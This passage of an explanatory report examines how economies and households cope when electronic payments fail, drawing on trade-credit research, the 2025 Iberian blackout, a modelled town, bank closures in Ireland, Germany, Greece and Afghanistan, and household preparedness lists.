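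His doubts about planning are harder to dismiss. After a blackout in April 2025, a Portuguese minister acknowledged that the country had lacked an action plan for serious crises. The government created an operations centre that November, according to Euronews (2026). A legal power to order deliveries is of little use if officials don't know which depot holds the fuel or who can drive the tanker, and it can't make a foreign company ship anything.

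Suppliers have reasons to keep delivering even when buyers can't pay immediately. A wholesaler's milk will spoil within days if it insists on immediate payment, and the wholesaler probably knows from years of dealing with a grocer whether the grocer will eventually pay. But the wholesaler can extend credit only as long as it has enough cash to buy more milk.

Some evidence on unpaid work comes from the 35-day US government shutdown of 2018 and 2019, when many government employees worked without pay. On the worst day, about a month in, roughly 10 percent of airport security officers were absent, compared with about 3 percent a year earlier. Most people kept coming to work, but they knew they would get back pay, and they could still use their savings and credit cards. Workers who could not buy food or petrol would probably stop coming sooner.

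### What happened to trade credit in 2008 and 2009

Korowicz's main evidence that trade depends on banks is the crisis after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Banks hesitated to issue letters of credit, and an index of the cost of hiring bulk cargo ships fell by more than 90 percent. But that index also falls when demand for shipping falls. *The Great Trade Collapse* (Bems, Johnson and Yi, 2012), a survey of the research, puts the fall in world trade between early 2008 and early 2009 at about 15 percent, roughly four times the fall in world output.

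The survey divides up the causes. The estimates come from separate studies, so they need not add up to 100 percent.

| Cause | Share of the fall in trade | Percentage points of the 15% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending | 65–80% | 10–12 |
| Financial shock | 15–20% | 2–3 |
| New trade barriers | About 2% | 0.3 |

Spending on durable goods, such as cars and machinery, fell by about 30 percent, while spending on services hardly changed. Countries trade durable goods far more than services, so trade fell much further than output. Firms also used up inventory before importing more, which may explain up to a fifth of the fall in US imports.

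Researchers compared similar exporters that used different banks, which largely separates the effect of losing credit from the effect of losing customers. In Peru, a firm whose credit fell by 10 percent exported about 2.3 percent less. In Japan, a firm's exports fell by 1 percent when the market value of its main bank fell by 10 percent relative to the bank's book value.

Economists still disagree about how much trade finance contributed to the 2008-09 collapse in trade. Amiti and Weinstein (2011), in *Did Trade Finance Contribute to the Global Trade Collapse?*, argue that it played a key role. *Trade Finance and the Great Trade Collapse* notes that six of Lehman's 30 largest unsecured creditors provided letters of credit. But Hallaert (2011), in *Why Boosting the Availability of Trade Finance Became a Priority*, cites an estimate that trade fell perhaps four times as much as trade finance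 between October 2008 and January 2009, which points to lost demand. *Trade and Trade Finance in the 2008-09 Financial Crisis* (2011) also finds that bank finance for trade fell by less than trade.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amiti and Weinstein attribute about a fifth of the fall in Japanese exports to the condition of the banks. If the same share applied to the $761 billion fall in world exports, finance would account for about $150 billion. That is a lot of trade, but most of the fall would still have had other causes.

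The survey also undermines one of Korowicz's central claims, that letters of credit pay for more than 90 percent of international shipping. Bems and colleagues estimate that banks finance 20 to 40 percent of trade, counting all forms of bank finance, and that buyers and sellers finance the rest between themselves. In Asian emerging markets, firms that could replace bank loans with credit from suppliers lost fewer sales. But sellers were more cautious with new customers. One American food exporter was more likely to ask them for payment in advance during the crisis than at other times.

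This evidence suggests that trade survives a shortage of bank credit better than Korowicz assumes. It is much weaker evidence about a payments failure, because in 2008 and 2009 buyers with money could still send it. Governments and development banks also supported trade finance heavily. The 15 to 20 percent figure covers only the direct effect of scarce credit, but the same financial crisis was also a large part of why people stopped buying cars. In the planning case, demand would fall immediately because even customers with plenty of money could not spend it.

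### When the power fails first

A power failure disrupts payments much faster than a payment failure would disrupt the power supply. On 28 April 2025, the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the failure to a combination of many factors, including gaps in voltage control. Digital Substation reports that the failure spread in about 90 seconds and that restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Some areas waited about 22 hours for power, according to *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025).

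*The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) found that the number of card transactions in Spain fell by about 55 percent compared with a similar day three weeks earlier. The systems that clear and settle payments had backup power and kept running, but shops and communication networks had problems. Payments at small shops fell by more than 80 percent at the worst moments, and many of them closed. Large shops did better because more of them had generators. Some could also accept cards offline, with the terminal checking the card's chip and PIN without contacting the bank.

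Fewer than 4 percent of cash machines had backup power. Many people could pay only with the notes they already had. From noon to midnight, card sales fell by 63 percent at supermarkets and 46 percent at filling stations.

Mobile networks failed more gradually. In Portugal, the share of users with no service rose from under 0.1 percent to over 10 percent within two hours, and to more than a third by the evening, as batteries and generators ran down. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, calculates that about 16 percent of MEO's customers were without service at the peak, compared with more than 90 percent at DIGI, a newer network. MEO had the largest battery reserves. In many parts of Spain, mobile connections took two hours longer than power to return, so shops with lights and working terminals still could not take ordinary card payments.

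Trade recovered quickly after the blackout. CaixaBank Research estimates that household spending fell by 34 percent on the day, but that people made up more than half of the loss within two days. Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025) found in *28A* that card spending was 37 percent above normal by 30 April. The blackout is strong evidence that a power failure stops payments within hours, but we can learn little from it about what would happen after a week without power.

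Power and payments could fail together in several ways. An order to disconnect data centres might cut off systems that both banks and grid operators use. A pandemic could keep both bank staff and repair crews at home. A long payments failure could cause a blackout by delaying fuel and maintenance. Crews would then have to restart the grid with less diesel and fewer spare parts than Spain and Portugal had after their 2025 blackout.

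Backup generators would not help for long, because their diesel comes from suppliers that also need to be paid and from filling stations whose pumps need electricity. A Portuguese parliamentary group has recommended at least 72 hours of independent power for critical infrastructure, and Lisboeta's *Blackout* reports that the group wants to count food shops and pharmacies as critical. The group also called for agreed procedures for refuelling generators, according to Lusa (2026). Seventy-two hours would have been ample in the April 2025 blackout but would cover less than a tenth of a five-week closure.

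### One town, day by day

Suppose the banks serving a town of 20,000 people are among the last to recover from the supplier failure, so nobody there can make an electronic payment for five weeks. The local power station has 30 days of fuel. Shops have four days of food, and households have another three days' worth. Workers have enough banknotes for two weeks of spending.

In the harshest version, the wholesaler refuses to deliver without electronic payment. Food runs out first, on day 4, and households finish what they have at home on day 7. Suppose another 5 percent of the power station's staff then stop coming to work each day, because they are looking for food or have left town. If the station needs 60 percent of its staff to run, it shuts down on day 16 with two weeks of fuel unused.

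A government guarantee on day 3 changes this, but only for the payments it covers. The table compares a guarantee of the wholesaler's invoices with one that also covers wages. Under the second guarantee, employers pay staff in paper vouchers, which shops accept because the government promises to redeem them.

| | No guarantee | Food deliveries guaranteed | Food deliveries and wages guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
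| Shops run out of food | Day 4 | No | No |
| Workers run out of money | Food runs out first | Day 14 | No |
| Homes run out of food | Day 7 | Day 17 | No |
| Power station stops | Day 16, for lack of staff | Day 26, for lack of staff | Day 30, for lack of fuel |

If the government guarantees only the deliveries, the shops stay full but workers run out of money on day 14. If it also guarantees wages, the town lasts until the fuel runs out, five days before the banks return on day 35. The government could also guarantee the fuel supplier's invoices. If the fuel comes from abroad and the seller won't accept the guarantee, the town could reach day 35 by using about 14 percent less power from the start.

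The guarantee is cheap. At $50 of food per person per week, it covers $1 million a week, or $5 million over the five weeks. Food vouchers add little to this total, because the shops use them in place of money to pay the wholesaler. If a tenth of the total is never repaid, the government loses $500,000, or $25 per resident.

The figure of 5 percent a day is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. At 2 percent a day, the power station in the town without a guarantee would stop on day 28, still before it ran out of fuel. The assumption about savings matters more. If the workers' two weeks of savings are in the offline banks, they may be unable to buy food on the first day, even if the shops are full.

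The wholesaler's behaviour matters just as much:

Days until shops are empty = days of stock ÷ (sales − deliveries)

If shops have four days of stock, sales stay normal and nothing is delivered, the stock lasts four days. If the wholesaler trusts its regular customers enough to keep making half of its normal deliveries, the stock lasts eight days, and with 80 percent of normal deliveries it lasts 20. But if frightened shoppers buy twice as much as usual and nothing is delivered, the shops are empty in two days. An early guarantee therefore helps partly by giving people less reason to rush to the shops.

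### Signs that services are about to stop

A power station can supply electricity as usual until the day its fuel runs out, so a planner has to track its remaining fuel and incoming deliveries. If fuel takes 12 days to arrive after an order, a station with 30 days of stock has to place a firm order by day 18. If it finds a willing supplier even a day later, it will run out before the fuel arrives.

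A change in suppliers' payment terms is an earlier warning. When a chemical company that usually gives a waterworks 30 days to pay asks for payment before delivery, the waterworks may still have weeks of chlorine, but it has lost the credit it would have used to buy more. The waterworks should deal with a single supplier itself, but if several suppliers change their terms in the same week, the government needs to provide guarantees.

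Average attendance can hide absences among the few workers a service cannot run without. A utility with 90 percent of its staff at work may have lost half of its control-room operators, so it should track attendance separately for operators, tanker drivers and repair crews. Requests for wage advances or petrol money may give several days' warning before anyone stays at home.

Deferred repairs are easy to miss because service continues. Crews that take parts from one pump to mend another no longer have a spare, so the next breakdown will cut off somebody's water. Telecommunications companies should also report how many hours of battery power and generator fuel each site has left, because during the power cut in Portugal the share of users without service rose for hours as the backups ran down.

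If power cuts begin to spread because stations lack fuel or staff, the assumption that physical infrastructure survives no longer holds. Delivering diesel then takes priority over moving money, starting with water pumps, hospitals and the telephone exchanges that repair crews need.

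## Checking the plan against cases where money failed and factories stood

Korowicz thought a banking collapse might do irreversible damage within three weeks. Ireland's main banks closed for more than six months in 1970, and the country's industrial confederation heard of no firm that had to stop production because of the closure while it lasted. Most of Germany's industrial machinery survived the Second World War, but its money had lost most of its use, and industrial output in the British and American zones stayed below half the pre-war level until 1948. Greece came through a three-week bank closure in 2015 fairly well, but Afghanistan's economy shrank by about a fifth in 2021.

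### Ireland, 1970: six months of uncleared cheques

Ireland's Associated Banks, which ran the main cheque-clearing system and held about 60 percent of deposits, closed in 1970 because of a dispute with their staff. They shut on 1 May, reopened on 17 November and needed until February 1971 to work through the backlog (Krueger 2018, *Money and Credit*). Other banks, with about 20 percent of deposits, stayed open, as did the Post Office Savings Bank. But those banks had few branches outside Dublin, and the post office did not offer full current accounts.

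People went on writing cheques. A cheque is an instruction to the writer's bank to pay someone, and it normally clears within days. With the banks closed, each cheque became a loan of unknown length from the person who accepted it to the person who wrote it. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes a publican near Dublin who was holding cheques for thousands of pounds and was not worried: "I deal only with my regulars". *We can all get quite well without banks* (Common Dreams, 2015) counts 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops that stood in for the banks. Ireland had about three million people, so there was one pub or shop for roughly every 130 of them, few enough for the owner to know who paid their debts.

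Cheques also kept banknotes moving. Factories needed notes for wages, while shops were taking in more notes than they could use or safely store. A factory would give a shop a cheque in exchange for notes and use them to pay its workers, who then spent them in shops. Wholesalers mostly preferred cheques to cash, so a shop could restock without using its notes. This kept food on the shelves, unlike in the previous section's town example, where the wholesaler refused to deliver on trust.

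Some cheques from well-known firms passed from hand to hand like banknotes. Nobody knows how many did, or how many payments each was used for. Krueger shows that if only one cheque in ten circulated this way, and each of those was used for nine payments, they would have accounted for half of all cheque payments.

Notes still ran short. The Irish Times' *Bank strike leaves firms paying price for cash shortage* reprints a 19 May 1970 article reporting that cash was draining out of the country and that firms were struggling to find enough for wages. British pounds, which the Irish accepted at face value, made up part of the shortage. The amount of British money in circulation rose from £5 million to about £40 million, equal to a quarter of the Irish currency in use.

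### What the Irish closures cost

The central bank surveyed firms afterwards. Fewer than 10 percent of manufacturers had cut imports because of payment problems, and fewer than 20 percent had cut back or postponed investment. But 60 percent of firms had moved staff from their usual work to manage money. A builder with ten employees complained that he spent Wednesday to Friday each week scraping together their wages, and said he would have employed 30 people without the strike.

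The effect on shopping is hard to estimate. The usual source is the economist Antoin Murphy's 1978 article *Money in an Economy without Banks*, but later writers summarize its results differently. Norman and Zimmerman say it found no harm to retail sales in 1970, while Krueger reports significant falls in two months out of seven. ESRI (1970), an Irish research institute, wrote that the dispute had delayed much of the data needed to judge the economy, and that strikes at cement works and British docks made the rest harder to interpret. The 1970 closure is therefore good evidence that an economy can keep going without its main banks, but it provides no reliable estimate of the economic cost.

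In 1966 a pay dispute closed 829 of Ireland's 836 commercial bank branches for three months. *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) cites two forecasts from before the strike, which put growth that year at 3.5 and 3.8 percent. Actual growth was 0.8 percent. The gap was about 3 percent of a year's output, or 11 days of production. A strike by British seamen overlapped with the closure and may explain some of the gap, though probably not much, because Irish exports did better than forecast.

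Much of the damage in 1966 came from the lack of cash. Many livestock markets closed, and people paid 1s. 3d. for the one-shilling coins that their gas meters took. The manager of a Dublin department store had as many cheques in his safes as he could afford to hold, so he stopped selling furniture and carpets on credit to strangers. Industries with larger stocks of materials and finished goods generally kept production up better. Retail sales fell for two months and recovered in the third, which suggests people learned to cope.

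### Why the cheques could not have gone on for ever

Krueger argues that the 1970 system would have broken down if the closure had lasted much longer, because people could write cheques but not settle them. By the end, some ten million uncleared cheques had changed hands. Norman and Zimmerman put their value at over £3,000 million, and Krueger at almost three times annual GDP, or about £5,000 million. When the banks reopened, a business could honour its own cheques only if:

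Good cheques received + cash + savings + overdraft ≥ cheques written

Suppose a shop takes in £10,000 of cheques a month, writes £10,000 of its own, and has £3,000 in cash, savings and overdraft. If 5 percent of the cheques it receives are bad, it loses £500 a month and can cover the losses for six months. If 10 percent are bad, it can cover them for only three. A cautious shop would try to write fewer cheques than it received. But every cheque one business writes is one that someone else receives, so if all businesses tried this, they would only reduce one another's sales.

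Irish retailers were getting close to that point. About 60 percent of those surveyed said that in a much longer closure they would have kept accepting cheques only for a limited time, or that they did not know how far they would have kept accepting them.

The banks also helped to keep the outcome mild after they reopened. They let customers overdraw, and their lending to the private sector rose by about 21 percent between February 1970 and April 1971. Many cheques cleared only because the banks chose to lend the money. Common Dreams reports few insolvencies, but Krueger, who draws on the official inquiries, describes an abnormally high number of bankruptcies. The police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, ten times the usual load, though most involved small sums. When the banks closed again in 1976, people remembered the bad cheques, and one pub put up a banner refusing to cash them.

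### Germany, 1945 to 1948: factories without usable money

According to the history *The Audit of Defeat*, bombing and ground fighting destroyed about 17 percent of West German industry's buildings and equipment, and seriously damaged only 6.5 percent of its machinery. German industry had invested so heavily before and during the war that its capacity in 1948 was still above the pre-war level. Yet at the start of 1946 it was producing barely a fifth of its pre-war output. According to Econlib, industrial output in 1947 was a third of the 1938 level.

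The Nazi government had paid for the war partly by printing money, which left Germany with too much of it. The amount in circulation rose from less than 6 billion marks in 1932 to 73 billion in 1945. To prevent runaway inflation, the Allied occupiers kept the wartime controls on prices and wages, so sellers had little reason to sell anything at the official price. On the black market a single cigarette could cost 40 marks. Tribe (2001) notes in *The 1948 Currency Reform* that a skilled worker in Hamburg earned about 10 marks a day.

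Cigarettes became a currency, and by early 1948 barter accounted for more than half of the transactions between industrial firms. Firms needed goods to barter with, so each held back stocks, which made materials scarcer and gave other firms reason to hoard too. By the end of 1947 many manufacturers had enough materials for a full year's production. They also spent a sixth of their revenue on food and other goods for their workers, who would not work for marks alone.

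Workers typically spent four or five days of a six-day week at the factory and the rest looking for food. The official ration was 1,550 kilocalories a day, about half of what Germans had eaten in 1936. In the early months of each year until 1948 it fell to 1,000 in large cities, and often to 800 in the industrial Ruhr. Hamburg recorded more than 20,000 deaths from hunger and frostbite in the winter of 1946–47.

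Money was only one cause of all this. Germany had lost its eastern farmland and taken in millions of refugees. The railways were so short of wagons and engines that coal stocks at the Ruhr mines grew from 318,000 to 1.2 million tons that winter, while factories elsewhere shut for lack of fuel. The occupiers also controlled foreign trade so tightly that exports in 1947 were about 5 percent of the 1936 figure. Britain and the United States spent $1.5 billion on food for their zones in three years, and many more people would probably have starved without it.

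### How much the currency reform explains

On 20 June 1948 the Western Allies introduced the Deutsche Mark. Each person could exchange up to 60 old marks for 60 new ones, about a week's pay, and received 40 of them at once. Wages, prices and rents carried over one for one, but a deposit of 100 old marks became 10 new ones, half of them in a blocked account. In October the authorities cancelled 70 percent of the blocked half, set aside 10 percent for investment and released the rest. The saver ended up with 6 marks to spend and half a mark to invest.

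German officials lifted many price controls that summer but kept ceilings on some essential foods, rents, coal and steel. Goods appeared in the shops almost overnight. Many came from the hoards, so this is evidence that firms wanted the new money, but not that factories had become more productive.

Economic historians have argued about the production figures ever since. Werner Abelshauser thought the jump after the reform was largely an illusion, because firms had previously hidden part of their output to sell on the black market or keep for later. He estimated the true figures from industry's use of electricity, which is hard to store. The table shows industrial production in the British and American zones, with 1936 as 100.

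| Quarter of 1948 | Official index | Abelshauser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 50.3 | 57.0 |
| July to September | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| October to December | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Rise from the first row to the last | 51% | 33% |

His method assumes that industrial output per unit of electricity changes only with the seasons. Ritschl (1985), in *Die Währungsreform von 1948 und der Wiederaufstieg der westdeutschen Industrie*, tested this on October and November 1948, when firms no longer had the same reason to hide goods. Electricity use implied an output index of 66.1, or 71.1 without the seasonal adjustment, but the official figure was 75.0. The assumption is therefore wrong, and the best evidence that the jump was an illusion no longer holds.

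Ritschl also looked at the French zone, which adopted the new currency at the same time but kept its price freeze and rationing for longer. Production there largely missed the autumn surge, although it had almost caught up by the middle of 1949. This suggests that the new currency did little for production until sellers could also set their own prices. It is only one comparison, and the zones differed in other ways, but it fits what firms had been doing before the reform.

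Even on Abelshauser's figures, output rose very quickly, by a third in two quarters. But he is right that recovery had begun before the reform, helped by repairs to the railways. The reform probably explains much of the speed of the recovery in late 1948, but not the recovery as a whole. According to Grunbacher, it also left too little money for long-term loans, even though the amount in circulation more than doubled by December.

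### Greece, 2015: closed branches and working cards

In June 2015, savers were rushing to withdraw their money from Greece's banks. *Greece shutters its banks after the ECB turns off the taps* (Smith, 2015) reported that the European Central Bank had refused to increase the emergency credit that was keeping the banks supplied with cash. The government closed the banks from 29 June to stop the run, as the United States had done in 1933.

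According to the New Bagehot Project's *Bank Holidays & Fund Suspensions*, customers could withdraw €60 a day per card while Greece's banks were closed, and cards and online banking still worked for payments within the country. People with money in the bank could therefore still buy groceries, but they could not withdraw all their savings in cash or send them abroad. The government planned to reopen the banks on 6 July, then postponed the reopening to 20 July. Some controls on moving money lasted until September 2019.

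Depositors still withdrew €2.8 billion during the closure, equivalent to withdrawing the full €60 on 2.2 million cards every day for three weeks. The cap slowed the run without ending it, which was probably enough because the government was negotiating for time.

The exemptions from Greece's capital controls were sensible. The Jamaica Observer's *Greek capital controls* (2015) reported that the withdrawal cap did not apply to foreign cards, which protected tourism, or to pension withdrawals. Payments abroad needed the finance ministry's approval, but payments for medicine were likely to be exempt.

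Foreign trade suffered more than shopping. In the first year of controls, imports of goods fell by €7.4 billion and exports by €2.4 billion, according to the Greek Reporter's *How two years of capital controls hurt Greek trade* (2017). Some of that fall was due to a large drop in oil prices, not the banks.

In October 2015 economists at the National Bank of Greece forecast that the Greek economy would shrink by 1.3 percent that year. In *Pre-emptive actions by the household and business sectors limit the recessionary impact*, they attributed most of the decline to tighter government budgets and credited preparations by households and firms with limiting the recession. This is weak evidence of how much the bank closures hurt the economy, because it is a forecast and comes from one of the banks that had closed. The low estimate is still plausible because people could pay by card throughout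 the closures.

Greece is therefore a useful test of how to stop a bank run, but it barely tests a payments failure. Its banks' finances were in doubt but their computers still worked, whereas the supplier failure described earlier disables the computers of financially sound banks.

### Afghanistan from 2021: lost aid and stuck money

When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, Afghanistan lost most of its foreign aid and access to about $9 billion of central bank reserves held abroad. CashEssentials' *Revisiting the cash shortage in Afghanistan* adds that the US government stopped flying in the pallets of dollar notes that the banks relied on. The central bank could not print new notes in the national currency either. In November, the United Nations' development agency reported that the banking system had nearly stopped working and that this was also obstructing humanitarian work (UNDP,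 2021).

The World Bank's *Afghanistan's economy faces critical challenges as it adjusts to new realities* (2022) estimates that the Afghan economy shrank by about 20 percent in 2021. Its *Urgent action required to stabilize Afghanistan's economy* (2022) estimates that income per person fell by about a third over the last months of that year. Services, which make up 45 percent of the economy, shrank by 30 percent in 2021 and another 6.5 percent in 2022, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan's contracted economy faces uncertainty, Afghan families are struggling* (2023).

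Before the crisis, foreign grants were worth about 45 percent of GDP and paid for three-quarters of public spending. If 44 percent of those grants was spent on Afghan wages, goods and services, their loss alone could account for a 20 percent fall in output, even if the banks had kept working normally. Lost bank lending cannot have contributed much, because loans amounted to only about 3 percent of GDP before the crisis, according to UNDP's *Afghan Banking and Financial System Situation Report*.

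The failure of payments did damage beyond that caused by the loss of aid. The World Bank links the fall in spending to the loss of aid, and the collapse of confidence in the banks to the frozen reserves and shortage of notes. Firms that could not pay suppliers closed or cut back. But the two causes overlapped. An aid agency with money in New York might have had no way to pay a nurse in Kabul, and her lost wages could count as either lost aid or a banking failure. When the United Nations began flying in dollars, it restored some aid and some cash at the same time, so the partial recovery does not show how much damage each cause had done.

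The same problem affects the evidence on hunger. CashEssentials quotes a New York Times journalist who blamed the cash shortage for soaring food prices and widespread hunger. A shortage of notes would make it harder to buy food, but so would losing a job that foreign aid had paid for. A planner can use Afghanistan to see how much damage the two shocks do together, but cannot attribute the 20 percent fall to the banking failure alone.

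### What separated mild from severe

| | Ireland 1970 | Germany 1945–48 | Greece 2015 | Afghanistan from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Main banks, cheque clearing | Money at official prices | Bank branches, large withdrawals | Withdrawals, payments abroad |
| Duration | 6½ months | 3 years | 3 weeks, then 4 years of controls | No clear end |
| What people used | Cheques on trust, British notes | Barter, cigarettes | Cards, online transfers | Scarce notes, later UN dollars |
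| Loss | Small but poorly measured | Output at a third of the 1938 level in 1947 | 1.3% fall in GDP forecast | GDP down about 20% in 2021 |
| Account records | Intact but out of reach | Intact, balances later cut by law | Intact and in use | Intact |
| Knowledge of who could pay | Essential | Little help, as sellers wanted goods | Hardly needed | Unclear |
| Cash | Scarce but circulating | Plentiful but unwanted | Rationed | Very scarce |
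| Food | Normal supply | Severe shortage | Normal supply | Widespread hunger |
| Foreign trade | Slightly reduced | Almost stopped | Reduced | Badly disrupted |
| Expected ending | Reopening, date unknown | New money on unknown terms | Reopening, date postponed | None in sight |

Food and foreign trade match the severity of the outcome most closely, holding up in the mild cases and failing in the severe ones. But Germany and Afghanistan had also just been through a war and a change of government, so we can't tell from four cases whether food and trade made the difference. Better evidence comes from German workers, who left the factories to look for food, as the power station's staff do in the town example. Output suffered even where the machines were sound.

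The amount of cash in circulation is a poor guide to whether people can buy what they need. Germany had far more notes than it needed, while Greece had to ration them. In both cases, notes helped only if sellers would accept them at the going price. A government that issues food vouchers during a payments failure could face the same problem. In the town example, $1 million of vouchers a week matches $1 million of food. If officials issued $2 million and froze prices, shoppers would empty the shelves and shopkeepers would start holding goods back for barter.

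Records and personal knowledge can partly replace each other. Irish shopkeepers could not check anyone's balance, so they relied on knowing their customers. Card terminals checked balances in Greece, so shopkeepers there could serve people they did not know. If records were altered, shops would have only personal knowledge to rely on, and staff in a modern supermarket know their customers much less well than Irish publicans did.

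Personal knowledge also had limits in Ireland. It worked for groceries and wages, but many property sales stopped because the deeds were locked in the closed banks. For months, the British government could not pay interest to some holders of its bonds because the list of owners, which nobody had altered or doubted, was in the Bank of Ireland's vaults. Officials in London considered paying anyone who produced a certificate at the embassy, but could not be sure who owned the bonds.

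A believable reopening date may encourage shops to give credit or discourage them, depending on how far away it is. Irish shops had no date and gave credit partly because they underestimated the wait. The central bank's survey suggests that many would have refused cheques from the start if they had known the closure would last six months. A bank that expects to be offline for five weeks should say so, since the shop in the earlier example could bear five weeks of bad cheques. An honest forecast of six months might make shops stop giving credit at once, so a government that has to make one should have guarantees ready the same day.

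What people expect their money to be worth afterwards also matters. The Irish expected the banks to honour old balances in full, so a cheque was worth keeping. In early 1948 German firms expected a new currency, so they bought all the materials they could with old marks and delayed selling their products. If a government intends to restore every balance, it should announce this immediately. If it may have to cut balances or replace the currency, talking about it for months will empty the shops.

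### Why none of the cases is a close match

All four countries got help from places where money still worked. Irish firms used British notes and Northern Irish banks, and the British and American governments fed much of western Germany. Tourists in Greece could use foreign cards, and the United Nations flew dollars into Afghanistan. In a worldwide failure, nobody could provide such help. The cases are therefore better evidence about the supplier failure, which affects a single country, than about a collapse that spreads across several continents.

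None of the four cases began with altered records. An Irish publican who accepted a cheque took the risk that the customer was short of money, but he could assume that the bank would reopen with the right balance. If the balances were wrong, he might not get paid even on a good customer's cheque. He would also be unsure of his own savings, which in Krueger's condition help a business absorb bad cheques. Shops would probably stop giving credit much sooner than they did in 1970, though none of these cases shows how much sooner.

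People in Ireland were also better equipped to do without banks than people are today. About 90 percent of the manufacturers and builders in the central bank's survey normally paid most wages in cash, and half of households received their income that way. Almost everyone knew how to use a cheque. Many people now rarely pay in cash and have no chequebook. The Irish also had a warning, which people would not get if a supplier were hacked. The banks had been working short hours for two months, so people withdrew extra notes before the closure.

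Modern shops have some advantages. A supermarket with a loyalty scheme records what each member usually spends, on computers that do not belong to a bank. It could let a customer who normally spends $80 a week run up a tab of that amount each week, much as the publican did for his regulars. A phone can also record a debt faster and more legibly than a homemade cheque, as long as the power and the network stay on. But a purchase history shows only past spending, and a cashier who has never met the customers cannot tell who has just lost a job.

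Norman and Zimmerman conclude that if closing the banks was costly in 1970, it would probably cost more in today's more complex financial systems. That seems right if the closure also stops card payments. The 1966 loss of about 3 percent of a year's output is therefore better treated as a low estimate for a three-month closure today.

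## What a household can prepare

A family whose bank went offline without warning would have to start with whatever was already in the house.

### Three days or several weeks

Most governments suggest supplies for three days. The UK government's *Be ready for emergencies*, a checklist for a campaign that began in October 2026, recommends food that needs no cooking, drinking water, medicine, a radio, printed documents and some cash. *Everyone should have 72 hours worth of 'war supplies', EU warns citizens* (Realfonzo, 2025) reported the European Union's first call for three days of supplies, and *72 hours without help* (Euronews, 2026) gave the same figure twenty months later. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also says three days, according to *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026).

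| Who advises | Food and water | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 days, with 3 litres of drinking water per person per day | Some, no amount given |
| European Union | 3 days | Some, no amount given |
| United States (FEMA) | 3 days, with a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day | Some, no amount given |
| Netherlands | 3 days | €70 per adult, €30 per child |
| Sweden | A week | About 1,000 kronor ($105) per person |
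| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Weeks | A few weeks' spending |

The Swedish cash figure comes from Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026). Austria and Finland advise keeping roughly €70 to €100 in cash per person, or enough for 72 hours, which is close to the Dutch advice.

The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) explains that households which can look after themselves leave the emergency services free to help those who can't. The three-day guideline is based on how long a family may have to wait for help, and has little to do with how long a disruption might last. That makes sense for a storm but less sense for a nationwide payments failure, since few countries have a substitute for card payments ready. James Kendra, who directs a disaster research centre at the University of Delaware, told Skinner that three days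 "is not enough".

Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, published his list in October 2026. As Landymore reported, it also includes a Starlink terminal for satellite internet, a battery, a generator, solar panels and a hand-crank radio. Other people who worry about AI recommend much less. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, warned in November that old American systems were failing to keep up with AI-powered hackers, but advised keeping three days of supplies, according to IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Warns AI Hackers Are Outrunning US Defences* (2026). The online essay *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparations, then going back to preventing the disaster.

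Stuhlmüller was preparing for attacks on power grids and the internet as well as banks. In the planning case the power stays on, so a family would get far more use from his cash and food than from his generator.

### The evidence for holding cash

The most detailed case for keeping banknotes at home is the European Central Bank study by Faella and Zamora-Pérez, which appeared after the Dutch advice and supports it. For each of four crises, they estimated how much cash people would have wanted without the crisis, using earlier data and, where possible, data from places it had not reached. They counted the difference between that estimate and actual demand as the effect of the crisis.

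| Crisis | Compared with | Actual demand | Expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 90 days from 24 January 2020 | The same months in earlier years | €616 million a day | €320 million a day |
| Invasion of Ukraine, first month, in five nearby countries | Spain, France, Italy and Portugal | €38 million a day | €28 million a day |
| 2025 blackout, the days afterwards, mainland Spain | Earlier withdrawals, adjusted for the calendar | 379 (normal day = 100) | 269 |
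| Greek debt crisis, seven months from December 2014 | Netherlands, Austria and Finland | €57 million a day | −€15 million a day |

The figures in euros are the notes central banks issued minus the notes they got back, so the negative number means that Greeks would normally have returned more than they took. The Spanish figures are an index of withdrawals from about 4,500 cash machines. The COVID-19 estimate is the least reliable, because the pandemic reached every euro country and left no unaffected one for comparison.

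Demand for cash clearly rises in very different kinds of crisis, even in the Baltic states, where people rarely pay with it. But the study measures how much cash people wanted, which doesn't prove that they needed it, and it doesn't test whether €70 is the right amount. That figure is based on work by Nibud, a Dutch institute that studies family budgets. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch households advised to stash away €70 in cash per adult* (2025), Nibud considers €200 enough for a family of four to buy what it needs for three days.

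Tom Dechaene, who supervised Belgian banks for more than ten years, favours keeping slightly more cash at home than the Dutch amount. He says in The Brussels Times' *Keep cash at home in case of cyberattacks* that it is "only a matter of time" before a European bank goes offline for a few days, "maybe longer".

### What to get first

The table lists preparations in rough order of value for a family with some money to spend. The last few cost almost nothing, so a family with no money to spare should start with those.

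| Item | Quantity | Where it helps | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 litres per person per day, for 3 days | An outage that also stops the taps | When it runs out, unless the family can filter more |
| Food | 2 weeks of ordinary meals | Outage, first weeks of a closure | When it runs out and the shops are empty |
| Medicine | As much as the doctor will prescribe ahead | Outage, closure | When it runs out or expires |
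| Cash | $200 for a family of four, later $400 | Outage, closure | When the family has spent it, or sellers no longer want it |
| Printed statements and identity papers | The latest statement for every account | Closure, and a collapse that starts with altered records | If no bank, court or government will honour them |
| Radio | One, battery or wind-up | All three steps | When stations stop broadcasting |
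| A second bank | Two weeks' spending | Outage or closure at one bank | When both banks are offline |
| Neighbours | Phone numbers, and a plan with two or three households | All three steps | When everyone runs short of the same thing |

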